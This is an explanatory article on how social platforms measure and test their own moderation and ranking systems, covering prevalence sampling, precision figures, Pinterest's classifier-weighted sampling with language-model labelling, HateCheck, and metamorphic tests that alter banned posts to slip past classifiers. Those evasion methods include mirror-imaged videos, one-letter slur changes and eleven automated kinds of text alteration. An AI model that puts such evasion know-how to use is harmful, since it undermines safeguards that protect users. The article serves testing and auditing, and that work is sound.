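# Internal auditing and red-teaming of recommender and content-moderation systems by their operators

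## How feeds and moderation work, and what a self-test is

Companies that run social feeds and video apps test their ranking and moderation systems to learn whether content they ban, or would rather not promote, still reaches users. The ranking system, also called a recommender, chooses and orders what each user sees. The moderation system uses rules, human reviewers and classifiers to remove posts, restrict them or push them down the feed. Classifiers are programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The company that controls both systems is the operator, and any test it runs on either of them is a self-test. Some self-tests are just regular counts. An internal audit is a planned and documented self-test, and in red-teaming the testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail.

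Operators publish only part of this work. Much of the rest has come out through leaks and lawsuits, so it matters whether a result was published by the company, quoted in a court document or alleged by a plaintiff.

### From upload to view

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, talked for two years with six online services, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Bumble, about how they moderate content. Its 2023 report, *Content moderation in user-to-user online services*, describes a simplified moderation process that may not exactly match any single service.

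When a user uploads a video, software first compares it with databases of known violating content (content that breaks the operator's written rules) and blocks it if it finds a match. This step catches only copies or near-copies of old material. A video without a match normally goes live within seconds. Just before or after it does, classifiers score it, with each score giving a level of confidence that the video breaks a particular rule.

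The operator decides what each score triggers. When confidence is very high, the software may remove the video on its own, which is common for spam. When confidence is lower, the video goes into a review queue with videos that users have reported, and it often stays visible while it waits. The operator may demote it in the meantime, showing it lower in the feed or in fewer feeds. A reviewer then removes or clears it, and the uploader can usually appeal a removal.

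The order of the queue matters because the queue never really empties, and there is always a larger pool of slightly less suspect posts behind the most suspect ones. Ofcom gives the example of one post that is very probably vicious hate speech but draws 100 views an hour, and another that is milder and less certain but draws 10,000 an hour and is climbing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed that it weighs how likely a post is to violate its rules, how severe the harm is and how fast the post is spreading. Any weighting leaves some violating posts up longer than a different order would have.

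AI increasingly does the work of human reviewers too. Meta said in mid-2026 that AI did about half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and an operator can test them against reviewers' decisions. Once a language model makes those decisions, the test measures only how often the two systems agree, unless people label a separate sample. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the company's experts still design, train and evaluate the systems.

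The ranking system chooses from the posts that remain after moderation. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study that Ofcom commissioned, describes the steps that most large platforms share. The software takes the available posts, filters out those that break the rules, picks a smaller set of candidates for the user, ranks them by predicted interest and then adjusts the order slightly, for instance to separate near-identical posts.

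In X's published code, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a component named Thunder supplies candidates from within the user's network. A model named Phoenix, built on xAI's Grok, then predicts the user's reactions from their history of likes, replies, viewing time, blocks and mutes. In the code the platform released in 2023, when it was still Twitter, a formula weighted each predicted reaction. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* points out that predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", weighed heavily. The app shows the user the top of the resulting list. A view is one showing of one item to one user.

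In this sequence, only the filter near the start and any demotion the operator builds into the ranking check whether a post is harmful.

### How unwanted content gets through

Moderation of this kind limits how many people see violating content. It cannot guarantee that nobody does, and it can fail at every step.

The most obvious failure is to miss a violating post. Sometimes the classifier gives the post a low score and no user reports it, so no reviewer sees it. Sometimes a reviewer sees the post but clears it by mistake or because the rule is ambiguous. Other posts are removed only after many people have seen them. Counting removals makes these late removals look like successes, although most of the harm may already have happened.

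Demotion fails in less visible ways. The software usually acts on a probability of harm, and Ofcom observes that many harmless posts also carry some, so an operator cannot demote every suspect post. The same post may score high on predicted engagement. The operator's settings then determine which signal carries more weight, and if it is engagement, the feed promotes a post that another part of the software had marked for demotion. Even when demotion works in the feed, anyone with a link can still open the post.

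The last route is through borderline content, which the rules allow but the operator or its users regard as harmful or unwanted. One video about strict dieting may be harmless to nearly everyone, but forty in an evening may harm a teenager with an eating disorder. A classifier that judges one post at a time will correctly allow all forty, because each one follows the rules. Most ranking systems, as Howard and colleagues explain, treat all subjects alike by default, so they can learn to recommend this material as readily as cooking videos. To find this kind of harm, a tester has to examine what one user saw over days or weeks.

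### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

Testers describe a classifier's errors with a few ratios that are easy to confuse. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 posts, and 1,000 of them violate the rules. The classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the violating posts, and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
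|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flags are wrong, even though both of the classifier's error rates sound excellent, because permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1.

This is why operators have people review flagged posts before removing them. If reviewers judged 95% of the flagged posts correctly, they would remove 855 violating posts and about 500 permitted ones, raising precision to 63%. They would also clear 45 violating posts, in addition to the 100 that the classifier missed. Operators can instead raise the score at which the classifier flags a post. This reduces wrong flags but lets more violating posts through, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

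For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported enforcement precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. To reach 90% in the example above while still catching 900 posts, the whole system could make at most 100 wrong removals, a false positive rate of 0.01%. An operator can reach 90% more easily by acting only on blatant cases and leaving doubtful ones up. A system can therefore have high precision but poor recall, and the precision figure does not measure how many violating posts remain.

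YouTube stated that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023. Because this is a share of removed videos, it excludes rule-breaking videos that nobody found.

Meta (2026) reported that in early tests its new AI systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its human review teams and made mistakes at a rate more than 60% lower. Twice as much could mean that recall rose from 40% to 80% or from 4% to 8%, and "mistakes" could refer to the false positive rate or to the share of removals that were wrong.

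By November, Meta was citing broader averages, with its AI systems making 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finding 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company gave these figures in response to employees who had told the Guardian that the systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Both accounts may be accurate, because an average over all languages can improve while results in a small one get worse. Meta's statement gave no breakdown.

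### How much, what and why

Operators can use a self-test to find out how much unwanted content gets through, what can get through, or why it does. Howard and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they sort methods by whether they give descriptive, speculative or causal insight. Much confusion about self-tests comes from mistaking the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

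An operator estimates how much violating content gets past moderation by sampling real views and having people label what was shown. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. Operators can also survey users about what they saw. Surveys are less exact, because people forget and disagree, but they can pick up content that users found distressing even though the rules permit it.

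Testers create artificial situations to learn what can get through. They test a classifier on banned material altered in new ways to avoid detection, open test accounts for invented users and record what the feed recommends, or run simulated users on a copy of the platform that real people never use. Red-teaming is also a test of this kind. One success proves that a weakness exists but does not show how many real users it affects. A run of failures is even weaker evidence, because the next attempt might have worked.

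To find out why users see what they see, the operator needs a comparison or a trace. In an A/B test, the operator gives randomly chosen users different versions of the ranking system, so any difference in what the groups see comes from the change or from chance. Engineers can also start from a known bad recommendation and work backwards through the recorded scores, switching off parts of the system to see whether the post would still have appeared. User surveys and samples of views can measure the outcome that an A/B test compares, but without random assignment they cannot establish what caused it.

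In most of these designs, a tester who relies on the production classifiers will find almost nothing, because those classifiers have already missed any violating post that appears in a feed. Howard and colleagues list other ways to find such posts: a slower, more accurate classifier that would cost too much to run on every upload, user reports, surveys, and tips from outside groups that track offenders' changing vocabulary. Each method also misses some violations, and a self-test can be no more accurate than the detection method it uses.

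The same study scored the methods for insight, cost and validity. A/B tests and backward tracing scored well, while test accounts and whole-platform simulations scored comparatively poorly. The scores are the research team's own judgements of how well each method measures the effect of a ranking system. An A/B test would be little help to an operator who wants to know whether a new account for a thirteen-year-old can reach self-harm videos in its first twenty minutes.

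### Self-tests, red-teaming and external audits

In a self-test, the operator chooses the question, has access to all the data and code, and decides whether anyone else will read the answer. This access is an advantage, because only the operator, or someone it lets in, can run experiments on live users or see the scores behind a recommendation. Howard and colleagues estimate that academic work trails the platforms' internal research by two to five years. But the tester is also free to make dozens of decisions about what to count and how, and these can bias the result unintentionally.

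An external audit is a test or review by someone other than the operator. Auditors who work without the operator's help choose their own questions and may publish what they find, but they see only public pages, the data interfaces that the platform opens to researchers, and what users agree to share. An auditor hired by the operator can in principle see as much as its staff, within the limits of contracts and privacy rules, but may not be free to publish. TikTok hired the software company Oracle to audit its recommendation and moderation algorithms, and a year later neither the methods nor the results were public. The law now requires some audits, which changes who chooses the questions.

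Either an operator or an outsider can red-team a system. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) deals with generative AI models, but its four steps also apply to feeds: forming a team and setting objectives, devising and trying attacks, analysing which ones worked, and acting on the findings and perhaps publishing them. Attacks on a moderation system are uploads instead of prompts, such as a mirror image of a banned video or a slur with one letter changed. The sponsor sets the objective, but the team chooses each attack based on the result of the last, so red-teaming is good at finding weaknesses that nobody had listed but poor at producing numbers to compare from year to year. In Britain, a company cannot attack its own systems with real child sexual abuse material, because possessing or making it is a crime.

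### The staged internal audit

Many writers reserve the word "audit" for work by independent outsiders. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, made the case for formal internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They argued that external audits usually happen after a system has already affected people, and that external auditors see only its outputs. Employees can examine training data and unfinished models before launch. They drew on aviation, medical devices and finance, where internal auditors leave a paper trail that others can check.

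Their framework has five stages, each with its own documents:

1. In scoping, the auditors settle which principles the system has to meet and write an assessment of whom it might affect.
2. In mapping, they record who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of the ways in which the system could fail.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the records that should already exist, such as descriptions of the training data and of each model's intended use, and note what is missing.
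4. In testing, they try to provoke the failures on the list and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the principles from the first stage, agree on repairs with the engineers and file everything, so that a later reader can reconstruct who decided what.

The order of the stages matters when a team tests a feed. If the team writes down beforehand that teenagers' accounts should not receive long runs of dieting videos, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that such runs do not count as a failure.

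The paper demonstrated the method on two invented clients, one wanting a smile detector for photo booths and the other a tool to screen for child abuse, so it provides no evidence of how the method performs in a real company. The method also suits a product with a launch date better than a feed whose ranking changes constantly. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that fast, iterative development is hard to audit, and that changing one part of a machine learning system tends to alter how the rest behaves. They also conceded that internal auditors share the interests of the company they examine, which can reduce an audit to "reputation management". They did not settle how a company should decide which systems to audit.

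They described the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", but commercial pressure pushes companies to work faster. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta was changing its reviews of new products partly because of a years-long push to use AI to move faster, as competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap grew.

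## Sampling what users actually saw

Prevalence, which operators estimate from a random sample of views, is a simple ratio:

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Operators count views because posts differ enormously in reach. Meta's *Prevalence*, the company's account of its method, gives the example of a post that might get a million views, a thousand or none. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 violating posts, of which 999 get ten views each and one gets a million. If moderators remove the 999, they eliminate 99.9% of the violating posts but only about 1% of the violating views.

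Meta acknowledges that counting this way assumes harm is proportional to views. Within one policy, a mild violation counts as much as an extreme one, and a view by a thirteen-year-old counts as much as one by an adult.

### How Meta and YouTube measure it

Meta's staff sample views from across Facebook and Instagram and label the content in each as violating or permitted. They check the whole post, even if the user saw only part of it. For some kinds of violation they use stratified sampling, drawing more heavily from places where violations are more common. Meta gives the example of sampling views in Groups at a higher rate than views in the main feed.

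Such a sample contains too many Groups views, so the analysts have to reweight the results. For example, Groups might supply 10% of all views but half of a 10,000-view sample. If reviewers found 25 violations in the Groups half and 5 in the other half, the raw rate would be 0.30%. Weighting each half's rate by its real share of views gives 0.14%.

Reviewers make mistakes, so Meta may have two people label each sampled post, with a third to break ties. If each reviewer wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts, and their errors are unrelated, the procedure wrongly flags only about 0.03%. A tie-breaker helps less on ambiguous posts because reviewers tend to make the same mistake on them.

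The estimate leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. It covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that supply more than 90% of views, but Meta does not sample every part for every kind of violation. If the parts left out supplied a tenth of views and had ten times the prevalence found elsewhere, the true figure would be nearly double the published one.

YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate. Its reviewers check a sample of viewed videos against all the site's rules, so a single rate covers violations as different as nudity and hate speech. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, but includes livestreams that have become ordinary videos.

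The figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Platform and rules | Quarter | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | Q2 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| YouTube, all rules except spam | Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

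YouTube's rate for nearly all its rules combined is less than half of Facebook's rate for violent content alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that users see less harmful content on YouTube, because the two companies have different rules and Meta counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, even if the user scrolls straight past it.

A small percentage can also represent many views. At YouTube's rate, 800,000 to 900,000 of every billion views are of videos that should not have been on the site. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube declined to disclose the total in 2021 because it thought a percentage gave better context.

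The trend is also hard to interpret. Google's series starts at 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and falls to 0.16–0.18% two years later. It halves in one quarter of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%, and stays near 0.1% through 2024. Google improves its method over time and does not mark the changes in the table, so a reader cannot tell how much of that drop reflects a real change on the site. New rules raise the rate, because videos that were previously acceptable now count as violations. YouTube recorded a slight rise after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025.

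Changes in labelling can move the figure even more. In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. It had given a similar explanation in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) for a rise in violent content on Facebook.

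If the newer labels are more accurate, Instagram's reviewers had been missing roughly a third of the violating views. The published 95% ranges did not reflect this because they cover only random sampling error. The old and new ranges do not overlap. YouTube warns that its own interval does not account for its reviewers' accuracy.

The latest drop in nudity on Facebook raises the same problem. Its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March 2026 that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the model that removes nudity and the model that labels the sample miss the same posts, measured prevalence will fall further than real prevalence. Labelling the same sample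 with both the old and new methods would show how much of the drop is real.

### The price of rarity

Most of a random sample of views shows nothing wrong, and this makes precise estimates expensive. The arithmetic appears in a paper from the image-sharing site Pinterest. For rare violations, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, approximate the margin of error at 95% confidence as 1.96 times the square root of prevalence divided by sample size. Solving for the sample size gives:

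sample size ≈ 3.84 ÷ (prevalence × relative margin²)

To estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, an operator needs about 384,000 randomly drawn views. Only about 384 of them will show a violation, and the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the sample has to be ten times as large. A reviewer who spent a minute on each view would need 6,400 hours, more than three years of full-time work, to get through the smaller sample for a single policy.

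For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. In its example, a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda means Meta is 95% confident that no more than 4 in 10,000 views contained any. Such a limit can result from a small sample as well as from a low rate of violations. Reviewers could report the 0.04% limit after checking just 7,500 random views and finding no violations.

In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Facebook engineers Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2021) explained one way to calculate upper limits. They reported that the company could get only about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy. They pooled labels from no more than 30 days because a longer window would have smoothed away sudden rises.

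The usual technique, bootstrapping, redraws many samples from the labelled posts to see how much the estimate varies. If the labelled posts include no violations, neither does any redraw, so the estimated prevalence and its margin of error are both zero. Torabi and colleagues instead sorted posts into five to ten groups by classifier score. For each group, they started as if they had already seen a small fraction of one violating post and of one permitted post, then updated with the real labels. With five groups, a group of 1,000 labelled posts and no violations gets an estimate of about 0.02%. The overall estimate is the average across groups, weighted by the number of posts in each.

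In tests on simulated labels with realistic scores, the method worked as intended at a true prevalence of 0.03% once it had more than 20,000 labels, and the true value exceeded the upper limit about 2.5% of the time. Bootstrapping set the limit too low more often. For a second policy, with a prevalence of 0.26%, the new method needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000. Facebook usually collected only about 30,000 labels for a policy in 30 days. The method counts posts that remain after automatic removal, whether or not anyone has seen them, so its results are not comparable with Meta's published prevalence.

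### Pinterest's daily estimate

Pinterest reduces the cost by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces. In production, each post, called a Pin, gets a daily sampling weight equal to its views multiplied by a risk score from the site's safety classifiers. A tiny constant added to the score keeps every Pin's chance of selection above zero, and a new Pin without a score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median.

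The software then draws the sample in one pass through the day's records. For each Pin, it picks a random number between 0 and 1 and divides the number's negative logarithm by the Pin's weight. It keeps the Pins with the smallest results. Pins with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be sampled.

A sample drawn like this has far too many violations in it. To undo the distortion, the analysts divide each Pin's views by the probability of drawing that Pin, a step known as inverse probability weighting:

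estimated prevalence = sum of (views ÷ probability) for violating Pins ÷ sum of (views ÷ probability) for all sampled Pins

If two Pins each have 10,000 views, one with a risk score of 0.5 and the other with 0.005, the first is 100 times as likely to enter the sample, but the second counts 100 times as much if it does. This weighting lets the system use the classifiers' scores to choose Pins without biasing the estimate, which matters because the classifiers have already missed any violating Pins still in the feed. Because the records also show where the views came from, the same sample gives separate estimates for search and the home feed, for each country and for old and new Pins.

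A large language model labels each sampled Pin using its image or video frames, its title and other text, and an expert-reviewed description of the policy. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove anything.

Before a new measure goes live, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with an expert-labelled reference set. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of the daily sample, and the experts update the reference set from time to time. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's labels cost about 95% less than human reviewers' labels, and that Pinterest now takes its measurements daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

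With the same number of labels, weighting by risk score found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating Pins in three policy areas as weighting by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest week-to-week change Pinterest can reliably detect is 5.0% to 6.5% of a policy's average prevalence. A 6% rise, for example, would take a prevalence of 0.100% to 0.106%. "Reliably" means that the test detects 80% of real changes of that size and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

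These are best-case figures, because the formula assumes that errors on different days are unrelated. Dobi and colleagues add that in many policy areas, daily swings come less from sampling than from shifting topics and how the model applies the policy, and more labels do not reduce the swings from either source.

The method is least reliable when the classifiers give violating Pins very low scores. Such Pins rarely enter the sample, but one that does can push the day's estimate up sharply. These errors cancel out over many days, but a single day's estimate may be too low or far too high. When the Pinterest team made the scores less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed right on average, but their margins of error grew by 27% and then by 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduced precision. Raising them to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary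 scores, because a handful of Pins that were unlikely to be sampled then dominated the result.

Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential for sensitive policies. Outsiders can rerun the simulation and check the mathematics, but they cannot tell whether a 6% improvement started from 0.01% of views or from 1%.

### When the labels are wrong

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer on Pinterest's reference set for adult content, but worse than the experts. Dobi and colleagues later compared several newer models in two policy areas. In one, the models' recall ranged from 14 percentage points below a single reviewer's to 4 points above it. A majority vote of three models caught a share of violations 5 points lower than the reviewer did, but the share of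 permitted Pins it wrongly flagged was also 2.7 points lower.

The vote cut wrong flags by 2.7 points, so the human reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the permitted Pins in the set. The rate on ordinary Pins should be much lower, because the experts deliberately fill such sets with hard cases. A reliable estimate requires that lower rate, since even a tiny false positive rate distorts the estimate when violations are rare.

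Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 show violating content, and the labeller catches 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which adds 999. The total is 1,899, a measured prevalence of 0.19%. Although the labeller looks accurate, its estimate is nearly double the true prevalence, and more than half of the views it flags show no violating content.

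If the analysts know both error rates, they can reverse the distortion with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In this example, that is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the analysts assumed a false positive rate of 0.15%, they would estimate the prevalence at 0.04%, and at 0.2% the formula would give a negative prevalence.

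Measuring the false positive rate also takes a large sample, because false positives are rare. By the earlier formula, measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 human-checked permitted items. These items also have to come from the same kind of sample as the estimate, since a set of hard cases would greatly overstate the rate.

Labelling errors can also bias a figure downwards. With the same 90% recall but a false positive rate of 0.01%, missed violations and false alarms almost cancel out at a prevalence of 0.1%. The measured figure is too low when prevalence is above that level and too high when it is below. Most of Meta's and YouTube's published figures are close to 0.1%, and neither company publishes its labellers' error rates with them, so a reader cannot tell whether the figures are too high or too low.

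Pinterest normally reports its figures uncorrected. It applies the formula when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the model's labels drift too far from human labels. It treats a sudden rise in measured prevalence as suspect until the model has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the Pins that contributed most. This extra checking makes sense when false positives are the main source of error. But if sudden falls do not get the same scrutiny, errors that understate prevalence and make the company look better will last longer than those that overstate it.

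According to Dobi and colleagues, most of the model's false positives are borderline Pins rather than harmless ones. A rise made up of false positives may therefore still mean users are seeing worse material, even though those Pins do not belong in a count of rule violations.

### What an average over views hides

Prevalence excludes borderline content by definition. *Detection and Measurement of Near-Policy-Violating Content in Online Platforms*, by Ordorica, Kiyantseva and colleagues, describes Pinterest's separate measure for it. Pinterest lowers the thresholds of existing classifiers for content such as gruesome or sexually suggestive images, and counts a Pin as borderline if its score passes any of the lowered thresholds. A second version adds Pins that closely resemble the clearest examples. The measure misses whatever the classifiers miss, because no written rule defines borderline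 content and nobody labels a random sample of it.

Dobi and colleagues found that views of borderline content were more concentrated than other views, both among images and among users. A single average doesn't show this concentration. If everyone on a platform sees 1,000 posts a day and prevalence is 0.1%, each person might see one violating post, or 1% of users might see 100 each while the rest see none. The second case is much worse for the people affected. An operator has to sample users as well as views to tell the two cases apart, and Dobi and colleagues leave that to future work.

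Ordorica and colleagues also use views to estimate which users like borderline content, by comparing how often each user sees it with how often others do. They argue this is reasonable on Pinterest, where more than 70% of views come from searches or from clicking on a related Pin. On an app whose ranking system selects nearly everything users see, the same comparison would mostly measure what the system selected, and could justify showing more borderline content to users who already see a lot of it.

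Prevalence has uses beyond quarterly reporting. Pinterest uses estimates based on it in A/B tests, and finds that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### Why removal figures look better

Operators more often advertise their proactive rate. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, this is the share of violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. TikTok's equivalent rate was 99.3% in the third quarter of 2025, when it removed about 204.5 million videos worldwide (TechArena, 2026). It removed 94.8% of them within a day of posting.

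Both figures, like YouTube's figure for automated detection, are shares of removed videos only. If users upload 1,000 violating videos and an operator removes 100, 99 of them before any report, its proactive rate is 99% even though 900 violating videos remain. The rate can also rise when users stop reporting videos. If a video gets most of its views on the first day, many users may see it even if it is removed within 24 hours.

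The state of Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and passages it had meant to redact from its complaint became public. In them, the state alleges that TikTok's internal documents record "leakage" rates, the share of violating content that moderation failed to remove. The alleged rates were 35.71% for content that normalises paedophilia, 33.33% for sexual solicitation of minors, 39.13% for physical abuse of minors, 30.36% for leading minors off the platform, 50% for glorifying sexual assault of minors and 100% for fetishising minors. The complaint also quotes TikTok staff calling the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading". TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picks quotations and takes outdated documents out of context.

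The leakage rates are consistent with a proactive rate of 99%, because a system can miss a third of violating videos and still find nearly all the others before a user does.

It is unclear what the leakage rates are percentages of. The total could be all violating videos, only those that reached a human reviewer, or the videos in a test. It may also have been very small: 5 out of 14 is 35.71%, 9 out of 23 is 39.13% and 17 out of 56 is 30.36%. Larger samples could give the same percentages, but a rate of 100% might rest on a single video. The figures are evidence that TikTok's staff found serious misses in these categories, but they don't reliably show how often users saw such videos.

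### Sampling the removals

An operator can also estimate how many posts it wrongly removed by taking a random sample of removed posts and reviewing them again. Appeals are a poor substitute because many people never appeal.

In January 2021, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that the company continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals so that it could reverse its mistakes and learn from them. The recommendation followed a case in which automated systems had removed an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer, treating its photographs as nudity although the rules allowed them.

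In January 2025 Meta publicly gave a rough estimate that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day, so even the lower figure would mean hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals daily.

Meta began publishing a regular measure of precision that December, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Precision* describes the method, which is similar to the one for prevalence. Staff relabel a random sample of the content Meta has acted on, sometimes with two reviewers and a tie-breaker. The sample covers most but not all enforcement actions. By mid-2026, Meta put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are better than the January 2025 estimate, but Meta did not explain how it reached that estimate, so they may not be comparable.

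About one action in eleven or twelve was therefore still wrong. Meta prefers to report mistakes as a share of everything people post, and by that measure it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in the third quarter of 2025. Both figures can be accurate, because the company removes only a small part of what people post. But Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items a quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million. Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period".

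Precision is easier to estimate than prevalence, because mistakes are much more common among removals than violations are among views. Estimating an error rate of 9% to within a tenth of its value takes about 3,900 removed posts, roughly a hundredth of the sample needed for a prevalence of 0.1%.

An operator can make fewer mistakes by removing less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (August 2025) reports that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. Removing 75% fewer posts with the same precision would also have cut mistakes by 75%. Prevalence is the natural check, since it should rise if moderators are leaving more violations up. Meta's prevalence figures for the first half of 2026 were stable in most categories, which is reassuring as long as the rules and the labels stayed the same. If a company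 drops a rule, posts that used to break it no longer count as violations, even though people still see them.

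## Test sets and machine-made variants of banned content

An operator can use a sample of views to estimate how much violating content gets through, but the sample usually contains too few examples of any one kind to show which kinds the classifier handles badly. Testers can look for weaknesses more directly by giving the classifier posts whose correct labels they already know and counting its mistakes.

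The simplest test is to set aside some labelled posts before training and run the classifier on them afterwards. But these posts have the same gaps as the training posts. If nearly every post containing a certain slur is hateful in both sets, a classifier can score well by flagging every post that contains the slur, without learning to recognise harmless uses of it.

### Testing one ability at a time

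*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a technique from software engineering, to expose such shortcuts. Each functional test is a small group of cases that require the same ability and share one correct label. HateCheck has 29 tests containing 3,728 short English texts. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs and misspelt insults. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word, or a text that quotes an insult to condemn it.

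The researchers started with 59 candidate abilities, taken from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Most cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group, so each of seven groups appears equally often. Five people labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and everything else made from its template.

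They then tested two commercial services: Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat.

| Share of cases labelled correctly | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Direct threats | 100% | 4.5% |
| All harmless cases | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 3.8% | 96.2% |
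| All cases | 76.6% | 33.2% |

The overall scores are the least useful part of the table. Hateful texts make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so a program that called everything hateful would score 68.8%, only eight points below Perspective. SiftNinja flagged few texts, but it flagged a larger share of the harmless ones (13.4%) than of the hateful ones (9.0%). In the separate tests, it missed nearly all hate without slurs and flagged most of the harmless texts that used slurs or words resembling them, which explains how this could happen.

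The results also depend on the cut-off. The testers counted a text as flagged when Perspective's score passed 50%, but an operator might choose a different cut-off.

Functional tests only show whether a classifier has the specific weaknesses they test for, so Röttger and colleagues recommended using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts. HateCheck also presents each text without the conversation around it.

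*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 36,582 cases according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The multilingual set omits reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without contempt, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Both commercial services had done badly on reclaimed slurs in English, so a classifier's scores on the English and multilingual sets are not directly comparable.

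### Changing a post but keeping its meaning

Writing and labelling thousands of test cases by hand is slow. In metamorphic testing, testers instead change an existing item in a way that keeps its meaning, and count a failure if the system's verdict changes. They don't have to label the new item, provided the change preserved the meaning. Engineers use the same technique on simulators of whole platforms.

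Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to text moderation. To find out how real users evade moderation, they had three people read 2,000 messages from four platforms. The readers judged 1,476 harmful and thought that 121 of these had been deliberately changed to avoid detection. From those 121, the team derived eleven kinds of change, affecting single characters, whole words or the surrounding text, and wrote software to make them automatically in English and Chinese.

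They first ran unaltered abusive, pornographic and spam messages through services from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and discarded any that a service missed. They then altered the remaining messages and calculated an error-finding rate for each kind of change:

error-finding rate = altered messages the service failed to flag ÷ altered messages generated

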